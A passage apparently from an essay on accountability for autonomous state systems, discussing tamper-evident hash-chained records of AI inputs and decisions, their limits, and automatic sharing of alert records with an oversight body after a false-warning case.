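The last two require records that officials cannot secretly alter. Davit Khachatryan, who writes about the law on the conduct of war, calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. One method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. This method reveals tampering only if someone outside the agency holds a copy of the codes, and it cannot reveal a conversation that nobody recorded. The officials in the Signal group had set some of their messages to delete automatically.

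*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state can be legally responsible for authorising an AI system even if the record of that decision never reaches a legislature, an independent body or the public. An oversight body should therefore automatically receive the record of every alert, including those that came to nothing. If it had received these records in the false-warning case, it would have known before the crisis that about five in six alerts were false, and the ministers could have had that figure when they voted.
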